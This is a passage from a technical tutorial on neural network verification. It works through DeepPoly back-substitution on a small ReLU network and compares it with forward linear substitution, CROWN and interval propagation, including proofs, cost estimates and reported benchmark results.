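In the second pair of ReLUs, the one on $x_7$ is stable because $l_7 = 0$, so DeepPoly records $x_9 = x_7$ with the interval $[0,3]$. The ReLU on $x_8$ is unstable, and its two candidate relaxations again have equal area, so DeepPoly takes $\lambda = 0$ and records $0 \le x_{10} \le 0.5\,x_8 + 1$ with the interval $[0,2]$.

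**The output $x_{11} = x_9 + x_{10} + 1$.** For the lower bound,

$$x_{11} \ge x_7 + 0 + 1 = x_5 + x_6 + 1 \ge 0 + 0 + 1 = 1.$$

For the upper bound,

$$
\begin{aligned}
x_{11} &\le x_7 + (0.5\,x_8 + 1) + 1 = x_7 + 0.5\,x_8 + 2\\
&= (x_5 + x_6) + 0.5\,(x_5 - x_6) + 2 = 1.5\,x_5 + 0.5\,x_6 + 2\\
&\le 1.5\,(0.5\,x_3 + 1) + 0.5\,(0.5\,x_4 + 1) + 2 = 0.75\,x_3 + 0.25\,x_4 + 4\\
&= x_1 + 0.5\,x_2 + 4 \;\le\; 5.5.
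\end{aligned}
$$

Collecting terms in the second line matters because $x_6$ appears twice, with coefficient 1 through $x_7$ and coefficient $-0.5$ through $x_8$. The coefficients sum to $0.5$, so only the upper line of $x_6$ is needed. Without collecting, the calculation would use the upper line for one occurrence and the lower line for the other, as if $x_6$ could take two values at once.

**The output $x_{12} = x_{10}$.** The lower bound is 0. For the upper bound,

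$$
\begin{aligned}
x_{12} &\le 0.5\,x_8 + 1 = 0.5\,x_5 - 0.5\,x_6 + 1\\
&\le 0.5\,(0.5\,x_3 + 1) - 0.5 \cdot 0 + 1 = 0.25\,x_3 + 1.5\\
&= 0.25\,x_1 + 0.25\,x_2 + 1.5 \;\le\; 2.
\end{aligned}
$$

The abstract element now has these further entries:

| Variable | Symbolic lower bound | Symbolic upper bound | $l$ | $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_7$ | $x_5 + x_6$ | $x_5 + x_6$ | $0$ | $3$ |
| $x_8$ | $x_5 - x_6$ | $x_5 - x_6$ | $-2$ | $2$ |
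| $x_9$ | $x_7$ | $x_7$ | $0$ | $3$ |
| $x_{10}$ | $0$ | $0.5\,x_8 + 1$ | $0$ | $2$ |
| $x_{11}$ | $x_9 + x_{10} + 1$ | $x_9 + x_{10} + 1$ | $1$ | $5.5$ |
| $x_{12}$ | $x_{10}$ | $x_{10}$ | $0$ | $2$ |

DeepPoly keeps the symbolic bounds in this one-layer form. It discards intermediate expressions, such as $x_1 + 0.5\,x_2 + 4$, once it has computed the numerical bound.

### Checking the property

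The proof needs a positive lower bound on the margin $x_{11} - x_{12}$. Subtracting the output intervals gives

$$x_{11} - x_{12} \in [1 - 2,\; 5.5 - 0] = [-1,\, 5.5],$$

which proves nothing. As in interval propagation, the lower end treats the $x_{10}$ in the two scores as separate quantities.

Singh and colleagues therefore treat the margin as one more affine neuron, $x_{13} \leftarrow x_{11} - x_{12}$, and back-substitute from there. The first substitution gives

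$$x_{13} = (x_9 + x_{10} + 1) - x_{10} = x_9 + 1,$$

and $x_{10}$ is gone before DeepPoly has had to use either of its approximate bounds. The rest is short:

$$
\begin{aligned}
x_{13} &= x_7 + 1 = x_5 + x_6 + 1 \;\ge\; 1,\\
x_{13} &\le 0.5\,x_3 + 0.5\,x_4 + 3 = x_1 + 3 \;\le\; 4.
\end{aligned}
$$

The margin lies in $[1,4]$, so the network assigns class 1 to every input in the square. The lower bound is the true minimum. The upper bound exceeds the true maximum of 3, but the proof uses only the lower bound.

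With more than two classes, each margin gets its own neuron of this kind. The proof does not use the output intervals. The scores of different classes usually depend on the same last hidden layer, so subtracting them while the expression is still exact lets shared contributions cancel, at least partly.

The same method works for any property that is a linear inequality in the outputs. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026) writes the property as $\mathbf{a}^T\mathbf{y} \le d$, where $\mathbf{y}$ is the output vector, and starts the backward pass from the expression $\mathbf{a}^T\mathbf{y} - d$. If the upper bound on this expression is at most 0, the property holds.

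The cancellation also depends on the order of replacement. If the analysis expanded $x_{11}$ all the way to the inputs before expanding $x_{12}$, it would replace the $x_{10}$ inside $x_{11}$ by its lower bound and the $x_{10}$ inside $x_{12}$ by its upper bound, and the lower bound on the margin would drop back to $-1$. Singh and colleagues note in *ConstraintFlow* that breadth-first order, which finishes a whole layer before moving to the previous layer, is more precise than depth-first order, though depth-first order allows more parallel work. Their program implements breadth-first order by always replacing the neurons from the latest layer first.

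### How good the numbers are

A general solver could instead minimise each expression as a linear program over the stored constraints. *ConstraintFlow* describes back-substitution as an approximate solution to this program, and Müller and colleagues call it a greedy algorithm, but Kern and colleagues state that under mild conditions it computes the same bounds as a standard solver, and much faster.

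Part of the difference lies in which constraints the program contains. If it contains only the symbolic bounds, back-substitution in a layered network finds the exact optimum. Once the values in earlier layers are fixed, each neuron in the current layer can take any value between its two bounds, independently of the others. The optimum therefore sets each neuron to the bound determined by the sign of its coefficient, as step 2 does. In the example, the abstract element allows $x_7$ to reach its computed bound of 3, although the true maximum is 2. At $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$, both $x_3$ and $x_4$ equal 1, and the upper lines permit $x_5 = x_6 = 1.5$. All of the error in $u_7$ comes from the shape chosen for the two ReLUs.

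The answer can change if the stored intervals contain information that the symbolic bounds lack. *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* reworks the same example network with $\lambda = 1$ at the tie, so that $x_5 \ge x_3$ and $x_6 \ge x_4$, but sets the concrete lower bounds of $x_5$ and $x_6$ to 0. This violates DeepPoly's domain invariant, although 0 is a correct lower bound on a ReLU output. Substituting back to the inputs then gives $x_7 \ge x_3 + x_4 = 2x_1 \ge -2$, while the intervals of $x_5$ and $x_6$ give $x_7 \ge 0$. The paper's analysis evaluates the expression with concrete bounds at every layer and keeps the best result, which here is 0. Müller and colleagues also keep the best candidate.

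With the original rules, the last candidate is always at least as good as the earlier ones, because the stored intervals follow from the symbolic bounds. The improvement need not be steady, however. For the upper bound on the margin $x_{13}$, the candidates are

$$5.5,\quad 4,\quad 4,\quad 5,\quad 5,\quad 4,$$

in order from the output layer back to the inputs. The value rises to 5 at $x_5 + x_6 + 1$, since the intervals allow $x_5 = x_6 = 2$, and falls again once $x_2$ cancels.

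### A whole layer at once

All neurons in a layer go through the same sequence of substitutions, so an implementation can process them together. Let each row of a matrix $M$ hold the coefficients of one neuron's current expression, and let the vector $c$ hold the constants. Crossing an affine layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$ changes them to

$$M' = M W, \qquad c' = c + M b.$$

For a ReLU layer, split $M$ into its positive entries $M^+ = \max(M, 0)$ and its negative entries $M^- = \min(M, 0)$. If the $j$-th ReLU is unstable, its lower line has slope $\lambda_j$, and its upper line has slope $s_j = u_j/(u_j - l_j)$ and intercept $t_j = -l_j u_j/(u_j - l_j)$. If it is stable, both slopes are 1 or both are 0, and the intercept is 0. For lower bounds, the step is

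$$M' = M^+ \operatorname{diag}(\lambda) + M^- \operatorname{diag}(s), \qquad c' = c + M^- t,$$

and for upper bounds $M^+$ and $M^-$ trade places. At the input layer, with interval ends $l_{\text{in}}$ and $u_{\text{in}}$, the vector of lower bounds is $M^+ l_{\text{in}} + M^- u_{\text{in}} + c$. Kern and colleagues give the corresponding formulas for a single expression and for any activation function that has one linear bound on each side.

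In the example network, the lower bounds for the layer $(x_7, x_8)$ come out as follows. Crossing the ReLU layer, where both $\lambda_j$ are 0, both $s_j$ are $0.5$ and both $t_j$ are 1, gives

$$
M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1\\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}
\;\longrightarrow\;
M' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ 0 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix},
\qquad
c' = \begin{pmatrix} 0\\ -1 \end{pmatrix}.
$$

Multiplying $M'$ by the first weight matrix then produces the coefficients in the inputs:

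$$
\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ 0 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}
\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1\\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}
=
\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.
$$

The rows read $0$ and $-0.5\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2 - 1$, as in the hand calculation.

In a convolutional network, most entries of these matrices are zero, because each neuron depends only on a small patch of the layer before it. Müller and colleagues track how the patch grows during a backward pass. If the patch is $p$ neurons wide, crossing a convolution with filter width $f$ and stride $s$ (the step by which the filter moves) makes it $(p-1)s + f$ wide, ignoring padding at the edges. In their example, one neuron depends on a $3 \times 3$ patch, and a further convolution with a $2 \times 2$ filter and stride 1 widens this to $4 \times 4$. An implementation needs to store and multiply only the coefficients inside the patch, but it can't store one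 filter for all positions. As Singh and colleagues illustrate in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, each ReLU contributes its own slope, so the coefficients differ between positions even where the original weights were the same.

In a residual network, a layer can receive input from two branches. Müller and colleagues substitute backwards through each branch separately, then add the two sets of coefficients at the layer where the branches split.

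### Why every hidden layer needs its own backward pass

DeepPoly works through the network from front to back. At each affine layer, it makes a backward pass to the inputs to compute concrete bounds, then uses them to set up the following ReLU layer. A single pass from the outputs to the inputs is not enough, because crossing a ReLU layer requires the lines that bound each ReLU, and these depend on the concrete bounds of the ReLU's input. For example, the bound on the margin uses the entry for $x_9$, which requires $l_7$ and $u_7$. DeepPoly computes these two bounds in a separate, earlier backward pass that uses the entries for $x_5$ and $x_6$.

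Back-substitution has little in common with backpropagation, which computes gradients in training. Backpropagation usually makes one pass from the last layer and carries the derivative of a single loss value. Müller and colleagues point out that back-substitution also has to start from intermediate layers, which in a convolutional network can contain orders of magnitude more neurons than the output layer.

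These passes take up most of the running time. Singh and colleagues give the cost for one variable as

$$O(n_{\max}^2 \cdot L),$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $n_{\max}$ is the largest number of variables in a layer. At any point the expression has at most $n_{\max}$ terms. Crossing an affine layer replaces each term by a sum of up to $n_{\max}$ new terms, which takes up to $n_{\max}^2$ multiplications, and there are at most $L$ layers to cross. A ReLU layer adds little, because it replaces each term by a single new term and perhaps a constant.

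Back-substituting the expressions for a whole layer of $N$ neurons through one affine layer takes on the order of $N^3$ operations. Bounding the $k$-th affine layer requires crossing up to $k$ layers, so the total for $n$ affine layers is $O(n^2 N^3)$, as Müller and colleagues state. For example, in a network with 1,000 inputs and ten affine layers of 1,000 neurons each, the passes cross $0 + 1 + \dots + 9 = 45$ affine layers in all. Each crossing takes $10^9$ multiplications, and the lower and upper bounds need separate passes, so the analysis takes about $9 \times 10^{10}$ multiplications. That is roughly 9,000 times the $10^7$ needed to run the network on one input, but the analysis covers every input in the region.

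### Stopping early

Since every layer already has valid concrete bounds, back-substitution can stop at any layer. Inserting that layer's stored intervals still gives a correct bound, though possibly a looser one than continuing to the inputs would give. Singh and colleagues describe running the full substitution for only a chosen subset of neurons, or stopping it at a chosen layer.

In the example network, stopping early doesn't change the margin's bounds. If the backward passes for $x_7$ and $x_8$ stop immediately and use the intervals of $x_5$ and $x_6$, then $x_7$ gets $[0,4]$ instead of $[0,3]$, and $x_8$ still gets $[-2,2]$. The ReLU on $x_7$ is stable either way, so DeepPoly still records $x_9 = x_7$. The entry for $x_{10}$ doesn't change either. The margin's backward pass therefore uses the same symbolic bounds and again gives $[1,4]$.

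Müller and colleagues use this observation to stop backward passes early without changing the symbolic bounds. They first run interval propagation to get rough bounds for every neuron. During a backward pass, they regularly re-evaluate the concrete bounds and drop a neuron from the matrix as soon as its interval shows that the following ReLU is stable. That ReLU's entry is already exact, so a tighter interval could not improve it. Under this rule, $x_7$ would need no backward pass, while $x_8$ would need a full one.

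Limiting back-substitution to a fixed number of steps saves more work but can lose precision. *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* notes that such a limit reduces the total work from $O(n^2 N^3)$ to $O(n N^3)$, making it linear rather than quadratic in depth. The loss of precision depends on the network, and a later section reports the measurements.

### Input regions that are not boxes

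Step 5 is the only step that uses the shape of the input region directly. A common alternative to the box is an $\ell_p$ ball, the set of inputs $x$ with $\|x - x^0\|_p \le \epsilon$, where

$$\|d\|_p = \Bigl(\sum_j |d_j|^p\Bigr)^{1/p} \quad \text{for } 1 \le p < \infty, \qquad \|d\|_\infty = \max_j |d_j|.$$

With $p = 2$ this is an ordinary round ball, and with $p = \infty$ it is a box with equal side lengths.

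Suppose back-substitution has reached the inputs with the expression $w \cdot x + c$. Writing $x = x^0 + d$ turns this into $w \cdot x^0 + c + w \cdot d$, so only the last term varies. Hölder's inequality limits it:

$$|w \cdot d| \le \|w\|_q\, \|d\|_p \le \epsilon\, \|w\|_q, \qquad \text{where } \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1.$$

For every $w$ there is some $d$ in the ball that reaches this limit, in either direction, so the smallest and largest values of the expression are

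$$w \cdot x^0 + c - \epsilon\,\|w\|_q \qquad\text{and}\qquad w \cdot x^0 + c + \epsilon\,\|w\|_q.$$

We get the lower bound by applying the first formula to the final lower expression, and the upper bound by applying the second to the final upper expression. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the closely related verifier CROWN, gives this closed form. When $p = \infty$, $q = 1$, so the correction is $\epsilon \sum_j |w_j|$. This gives the same bounds as replacing each input with the lower or upper end of its interval, depending on the sign of its coefficient.

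In the example network, the final upper expression for $x_{11}$ was $x_1 + 0.5\,x_2 + 4$, which has a maximum of 5.5 on the square and $4 + \sqrt{1.25} \approx 5.12$ on the disc of radius 1 inside it. The bound for the disc still uses the ReLU lines that DeepPoly computed for the square, which are valid on the disc but looser than necessary. Using the disc from the start also tightens the intervals in the first layer, since $x_1 + x_2$ then lies within $\pm\sqrt{2}$ instead of $\pm 2$. This lowers the upper lines, and the bound on $x_7$ drops from 3 to $1 + \sqrt{2} \approx 2.41$.

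## When is back-substitution tighter than substituting forward, and when is it looser?

Back-substitution needs a separate backward pass for every layer, while two faster methods go through the network only once, from front to back. On the example network, both give wider bounds than back-substitution, and neither proves the property. For a fixed choice of ReLU lines, back-substitution is provably never looser than forward linear substitution or DeepPoly's own stored intervals. It can still be looser than plain interval propagation, because DeepPoly sometimes picks an unhelpful lower line for a ReLU.

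### Two ways of going forward

Where interval propagation stores two numbers per neuron, forward linear substitution stores two linear expressions, both written in the inputs. Call them $F_i^{\le}$ and $F_i^{\ge}$. For an affine neuron $x_i = v + \sum_j w_j x_j$, the lower expression is

$$F_i^{\le} = v + \sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j\,F_j^{\le} + \sum_{j:\,w_j<0} w_j\,F_j^{\ge},$$

and the upper expression follows by swapping $F_j^{\le}$ and $F_j^{\ge}$. The smallest value of $F_i^{\le}$ and the largest value of $F_i^{\ge}$ over the input region give the concrete bounds $l_i$ and $u_i$. If $x_i$ feeds an unstable ReLU, the lower expression of the output is $\lambda F_i^{\le}$ and the upper one is $u_i(F_i^{\ge} - l_i)/(u_i - l_i)$.

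*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi et al., 2020) defines both directions for general network structures. The forward mode expresses each neuron's bounds in terms of the inputs and passes them to the next neurons. The backward mode is back-substitution.

Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, arrive at forward linear substitution by limiting back-substitution. They take CROWN, whose default ReLU lines are the same as DeepPoly's, and stop each backward pass after a fixed number of layers. There they replace each neuron with its stored linear bounds in terms of the inputs, rather than its stored interval. With a limit of one layer, this is forward linear substitution, which they call linear bound propagation.

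Forward linear substitution is attractive because its work grows linearly with depth, while the work of full back-substitution grows quadratically. In the earlier example with ten affine layers, it makes 9 affine-layer crossings instead of 45. It also needs less memory, since it only keeps coefficients between the inputs and each layer. On a small MNIST classifier, Lyu and colleagues measured 0.006 seconds per image for interval propagation, 0.027 for forward linear substitution and 0.25 for CROWN.

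### The example network, four ways

In the example network, the first two layers come out the same whether one substitutes forward or backward. The expressions for $x_3$ and $x_4$ are exact, so the forward method stores

$$0 \le x_5 \le 0.5\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2 + 1, \qquad 0 \le x_6 \le 0.5\,x_1 - 0.5\,x_2 + 1.$$

Adding and subtracting these gives the same expressions for $x_7$ and $x_8$ that back-substitution reached, and so the same intervals. Both methods therefore use the same lines for the second pair of ReLUs, and the forward method stores

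$$0 \le x_9 \le x_1 + 2, \qquad 0 \le x_{10} \le 0.25\,x_1 + 0.25\,x_2 + 1.5.$$

The methods part ways at the output layer. For $x_{11} = x_9 + x_{10} + 1$, the forward method adds the stored expressions:

$$1 \le x_{11} \le 1.25\,x_1 + 0.25\,x_2 + 4.5 \le 6.$$

Back-substitution gave an upper bound of 5.5. For the margin $x_{13} = x_{11} - x_{12}$, the forward method subtracts the upper expression of $x_{12}$, which is that of $x_{10}$, from the lower expression of $x_{11}$:

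$$x_{13} \ge 1 - (0.25\,x_1 + 0.25\,x_2 + 1.5) = -0.25\,x_1 - 0.25\,x_2 - 0.5 \ge -1.$$

The proof fails. The table puts these results beside interval propagation, the bounds that Singh and colleagues obtained by back-substitution, and the true ranges.

| Quantity | Interval propagation | Forward linear substitution | Back-substitution | True range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_7$ | $[0,4]$ | $[0,3]$ | $[0,3]$ | $[0,2]$ |
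| $x_8$ | $[-2,2]$ | $[-2,2]$ | $[-2,2]$ | $[-2,2]$ |
| $x_{10}$ | $[0,2]$ | $[0,2]$ | $[0,2]$ | $[0,2]$ |
| $x_{11}$ | $[1,7]$ | $[1,6]$ | $[1,5.5]$ | $[1,5]$ |
| $x_{13}$ | $[-1,7]$ | $[-1,6]$ | $[1,4]$ | $[1,3]$ |

The forward method fails on the margin because of how it handles $x_{10}$. By the time it reaches the margin, it has replaced $x_{10}$ by 0 in the lower bound of $x_{11}$ and by $0.25\,x_1 + 0.25\,x_2 + 1.5$ in the upper bound of $x_{12}$. Both bounds now contain only inputs, with no record that $x_{10}$ contributed to each, so the $x_{10}$ terms can't cancel as they did in back-substitution.

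This failure is easy to fix because no ReLU lies between the scores and the margin. One can combine the last two affine steps beforehand and analyse $x_{13} \leftarrow x_9 + 1$ directly. Forward linear substitution then gives $[1,4]$, and even interval propagation gives $[1,5]$, which is enough for the proof.

The precision lost on $x_{11}$ cannot be recovered in the same way, because the cancellation happens across a ReLU layer. Back-substitution combines the coefficients of $x_6$, 1 from $x_7$ and $-0.5$ from $x_8$, and then uses only the upper line of $x_6$. The forward method uses the upper line for the occurrence in $x_7$ and the lower line for the one in $x_8$ before the coefficients can be combined. Back-substitution can therefore prove that $x_{11}$ stays below 5.8, while forward linear substitution cannot.

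### Proof that merging first never hurts

The example suggests a general rule: add up a neuron's coefficients before choosing between its lower and its upper bound. To prove that this never makes the result worse, write $B(e)$ for the expression in the inputs that back-substitution reaches when it bounds a linear expression $e$ from below, just before it inserts the input intervals. The corresponding upper expression is $-B(-e)$. Constants pass through unchanged, and $B(ce) = c\,B(e)$ for $c \ge 0$, since a positive factor doesn't affect which bounds the method picks. The claim is that for any two expressions $e$ and $f$,

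$$B(e+f) \ \ge\ B(e) + B(f) \qquad \text{at every point of the input region.}$$

In words, the back-substituted lower bound of a sum is at least the sum of the back-substituted lower bounds.

**One neuron.** Suppose a neuron has symbolic bounds $L$ and $U$, and occurs in $e$ with coefficient $p$ and in $f$ with coefficient $q$. If $p$ and $q$ have the same sign, both occurrences use the same bound, and merging changes nothing. Now let $p > 0 > q$. Treating $e$ and $f$ separately gives $pL + qU$. Merging first gives $(p+q)L$ if $p + q \ge 0$ and $(p+q)U$ otherwise. The differences are

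$$
\begin{aligned}
(p+q)L - (pL + qU) &= |q|\,(U - L),\\
(p+q)U - (pL + qU) &= p\,(U - L).
\end{aligned}
$$

So merging adds a term $\delta\,(U - L)$, where $\delta$ is the smaller of $|p|$ and $|q|$, and in particular $\delta \ge 0$.

**The added term stays non-negative.** The term $U - L$ is an expression in earlier neurons, so it must also be back-substituted to the inputs. Having $U \ge L$ at the start is not enough, because the replacements could make the expression negative. For affine neurons and stable ReLUs, $U - L = 0$. For an unstable ReLU with input $z$ and concrete bounds $[l,u]$, $U - L = cz + t$ for some numbers $c$ and $t$. Back-substitution replaces $z$ with its lower expression $B(z)$ if $c \ge 0$, and with its upper expression $-B(-z)$ if $c < 0$.

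At any input in the region, $B(z)$ is at least $l$, because $l$ is the minimum of $B(z)$ over the region. It is also at most the true value of $z$, which is at most $u$. Similarly, $-B(-z)$ lies in $[l,u]$. So at each input, $B(U-L)$ equals the value of $U-L$ at some point of $[l,u]$. Since $U \ge \max(0,z) \ge L$ on that interval, $B(U-L) \ge 0$ on the whole input region.

**All layers.** The rest is induction over the layers. Let $S(e)$ be the expression after replacing all neurons of the latest layer. Then

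$$S(e+f) = S(e) + S(f) + \sum_j \delta_j\,(U_j - L_j),$$

where every term on the right contains only earlier neurons. If the claim holds for expressions in earlier neurons, then

$$B(e+f) \ \ge\ B(e) + B(f) + \sum_j \delta_j\, B(U_j - L_j) \ \ge\ B(e) + B(f).$$

For expressions that contain only inputs, $B(e) = e$, so the two sides are equal and the induction has its starting point.

The comparison with forward linear substitution follows. Suppose that for every earlier neuron the forward method's lower expression is no higher than the back-substituted one, and its upper expression no lower. For an affine neuron $x_i = v + \sum_j w_j x_j$ this gives

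$$F_i^{\le} \ \le\ v + \sum_j B(w_j x_j) \ \le\ B(x_i).$$

The ReLU lines never have negative slopes, so they preserve the ordering. At every layer and every input, the back-substituted lower expression is therefore at least as high as the forward one, and the back-substituted upper expression is no higher than the forward one.

If back-substitution stops at some layer and inserts the stored intervals there, the resulting lower bound is a sum of separately minimised terms. By the claim, carrying the whole expression back to the inputs gives a lower bound at least as high.

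In the example, $\delta = 0.5$ for $x_6$ in the upper bound of $x_{11}$, and $U - L = 0.5\,x_4 + 1$. Their product is $0.25\,x_1 - 0.25\,x_2 + 0.5$, which equals the forward expression, $1.25\,x_1 + 0.25\,x_2 + 4.5$, minus the back-substituted one, $x_1 + 0.5\,x_2 + 4$.

Caching can reintroduce the loss of precision. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* runs ReuseCert, a variant of DeepPoly that stores expressions from earlier backward passes and reuses them at later layers. ReuseCert is usually faster than DeepPoly but less precise. A plausible reason is that the bound used to replace each neuron is already fixed in a stored expression.

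### What the guarantee depends on

The proof compares two methods that use the same ReLU lines. In practice each method would compute its own intervals and then choose lines from them, and a tighter interval can lead to a worse line. Extend the example network by

$$z \leftarrow 3.4 - x_{11}, \qquad y \leftarrow \max(0, z).$$

Forward linear substitution gives $x_{11} \in [1,6]$, so $z \in [-2.6, 2.4]$. The negative side of this interval is longer, so the area rule sets $\lambda = 0$ and the lower bound on $y$ is 0. Back-substitution gives the tighter interval $x_{11} \in [1, 5.5]$, so $z \in [-2.1, 2.4]$. The positive side is now longer, so the rule sets $\lambda = 1$ and the lower bound on $y$ is $-2.1$. Back-substitution therefore gives a looser lower bound on $y$, even though its interval for $z$ is tighter. If both methods used $\lambda = 0$, both would get a lower bound of 0.

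The guarantee also assumes that $l$ and $u$ come from full back-substitution, which the proof uses to show that $B(z)$ stays inside $[l,u]$. Wider intervals also work, because they still contain $B(z)$. Tighter intervals from another source can break the guarantee, because $L \le U$ is only guaranteed on $[l,u]$, and back-substitution may evaluate $U - L$ outside that interval. The bound at an intermediate layer can then be tighter than the final one.

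*BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) searches for all inputs that lead to a given set of outputs, in networks with polynomial activation functions. It splits the problem by restricting hidden neurons to part of their range. The input box doesn't contain these restrictions, so substituting all the way back to the inputs can lose them and give a looser bound. *BernBRS* therefore evaluates the bound at every layer and keeps the tightest result.

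*Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) describes BALANCE Cert, a version of DeepPoly that normally stops back-substitution after two layers and runs the full pass only when a heuristic check finds the result too imprecise. Given the ReLU lines already chosen at that point, the full pass can tighten the intervals but never loosen them.

Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee applies only to the bound at the end of the pass. Going back one more layer may temporarily loosen the bound, as it did for the upper bound on the example's margin. *On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification* (Zelazny, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the trade-off behind this. Each replacement loosens the expression or leaves it unchanged, so any gain comes from inserting intervals at a layer where they describe the possible values more accurately. Intervals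 describe a box-shaped input region exactly, because the inputs vary independently. At a hidden layer, they include combinations of values that never occur, and those included at an earlier layer may loosen the bound more. If an analysis stops before the input layer, going back one more layer would therefore not necessarily have tightened the bound.

The same paper explains some of the remaining error. Back-substitution bounds $x_7$ by $x_1 + 2$, which reaches 3, although $x_7$ never exceeds 2. Each upper ReLU line touches its ReLU only at the two ends of the interval, and no input puts both ReLUs at an end at once, so $x_1 + 2$ lies at least 1 above $x_7$ everywhere on the square. Zelazny and colleagues call such a bound detached. They use an exact solver to find a lower limit on the gap and subtract it from the bound. Subtracting the full gap of 1 here gives $x_1 + 1 \le 2$, the true maximum,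 but calling the solver at every step adds a lot of computation.

### Losing to plain intervals

The guarantee about stored intervals doesn't extend to interval propagation, because DeepPoly's stored intervals can be looser. When $\lambda = 1$, DeepPoly stores the negative lower bound $l$ for a ReLU output, where interval propagation would store 0. This difference can make back-substitution's bounds looser than those from interval propagation.

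Take one input $x \in [-1,1]$ and the sum

$$\max(0, x) + \max(0,\ 0.5 - x).$$

The sum's true minimum is 0.5. For $x$ between 0 and 0.5, the two terms add up to exactly 0.5, and outside that range one of them alone exceeds 0.5. Interval propagation gives a lower bound of 0 for each term, and therefore 0 for the sum.

DeepPoly applies the area rule to each ReLU. The left ReLU's input ranges over $[-1,1]$, so the two candidate areas are equal, and DeepPoly takes $\lambda = 0$, which makes the lower line 0. The right ReLU's input ranges over $[-0.5, 1.5]$, so $\lambda = 1$ and the lower line is $0.5 - x$. The lower lines sum to $0.5 - x$, which has a minimum of $-0.5$. Interval propagation could prove that the sum of the ReLU outputs plus 0.25 is positive, but DeepPoly could not.

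All four combinations of slopes are valid, and the results differ widely:

| $\lambda$ for $\max(0,x)$ | $\lambda$ for $\max(0,0.5-x)$ | Lower expression | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $0$ | $0$ |
| 1 | 0 | $x$ | $-1$ |
| 0 | 1 | $0.5 - x$ | $-0.5$ |
| 1 | 1 | $0.5$ | $0.5$ |

With $\lambda = 1$ for both ReLUs, $x$ cancels and the bound is exact. The area rule chooses $\lambda$ for each ReLU separately, so it can't take this cancellation into account.

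Only the lower line $y \ge x$ can make back-substitution looser than interval propagation, because it gives a worse bound wherever $x$ is negative. The other lower line, $y \ge 0$, is at least as good as interval propagation's lower bound. The upper line runs from $(l,0)$ to $(u,u)$, so it never exceeds $u$, the constant upper bound that interval propagation uses.

This suggests setting $\lambda = 0$ for every unstable ReLU, and with that choice back-substitution is never looser than interval propagation. To prove this by induction, suppose that all earlier intervals from back-substitution lie inside those from interval propagation. For an affine neuron, back-substitution gives bounds at least as tight as inserting its own stored intervals would, so the new interval also lies inside the one from interval propagation. For an unstable ReLU, DeepPoly stores $[0,u]$, while interval propagation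 gives the same lower bound and an upper bound of at least $u$. For a stable ReLU, both methods apply the function to the endpoints of their intervals, which preserves the containment.

Lyu and colleagues prove a more detailed version. They observe that interval propagation is a special case of CROWN in which both bounding lines of every neuron are constants, and they use an earlier result that tighter lines always give tighter bounds. Their "tight" strategy picks lines that are at least as good as those constants everywhere on $[l,u]$, which forces $\lambda = 0$ for an unstable ReLU. They compare five methods under this strategy. Interval propagation is never tighter than forward linear substitution, which is never tighter than a hybrid that uses forward linear substitution for the hidden layers and one full backward pass for the output. The hybrid is never tighter than CROWN. The fifth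 method, CROWN-IBP, uses interval propagation for the hidden layers and a backward pass for the output. It falls between interval propagation and the hybrid, but they don't rank it against forward linear substitution.

Lyu and colleagues were trying to explain why CROWN, normally far tighter than interval propagation, had turned out to be very loose on networks whose training loss includes interval bounds. They tested this on a convolutional network trained that way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. They used 100 test images and allowed each pixel value to change by up to $8/255$. The verified error is the percentage of images for which the method can't guarantee the right answer.

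| Lower lines | Measure | Intervals | CROWN-IBP | Forward linear | Forward linear, backward pass at output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area rule | Verified error | 70.10% | 85.66% | 100% | 99.99% |
| Area rule | Mean lower bound on margin | 2.13 | −12.0 | −245,860 | −151,630 |
| $\lambda = 0$ | Verified error | 70.10% | 70.01% | 70.05% | 69.98% |
| $\lambda = 0$ | Mean lower bound on margin | 2.125 | 2.152 | 2.128 | 2.152 |

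With the area rule, the linear methods are useless on this network. With $\lambda = 0$, they are slightly better than intervals, as the theorem implies. Full CROWN is missing because it exceeded the 12 GB of GPU memory and took about half an hour per image on a CPU. The table therefore shows how the lower lines affect related methods that need less computation, but not how they affect full back-substitution.

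Lyu and colleagues' explanation is that training tuned the weights for constant lines, so lines that can fall below those constants loosen the bounds. This looseness can build up from layer to layer. The relaxation of a ReLU with $\lambda = 1$ allows negative outputs that the network never produces, which widens the intervals of the next layer. Some ReLUs there that are always off then look unstable and add errors of their own.

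Even with $\lambda = 0$, the gain over intervals is tiny in the interval-trained network, because most of its ReLUs are always off and every method gives 0 for those. In a normally trained network, more than 95% of ReLUs were unstable, and the linear methods were several orders of magnitude tighter than intervals. The area rule usually gave tighter bounds than $\lambda = 0$ there, so neither rule is best for all networks. A safeguard that takes little compute is to run interval propagation as well and keep the better bound for each neuron. However, because this introduces intervals from another source, the final value of a backward pass is no longer always the best one.

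### Smaller regions and sudden jumps

With the area rule, shrinking the input region sometimes loosens the bounds. For $y = \max(0,x)$ with $x \in [-1,1]$, DeepPoly sets $\lambda = 0$ and gets $y \ge 0$. For $x \in [-0.9, 1]$, it sets $\lambda = 1$ and gets $y \ge x \ge -0.9$. The bound of 0 still holds because the smaller region lies inside the larger one, but an analysis that starts afresh on the smaller region doesn't find it.

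Splitting an input region into pieces and analysing each one separately usually tightens the bounds, because shorter intervals leave a smaller gap between the lines that bound each ReLU. However, a piece can get a looser bound than the whole region had. The whole region's bounds remain valid on every piece, so a tool can use whichever bound is tighter.

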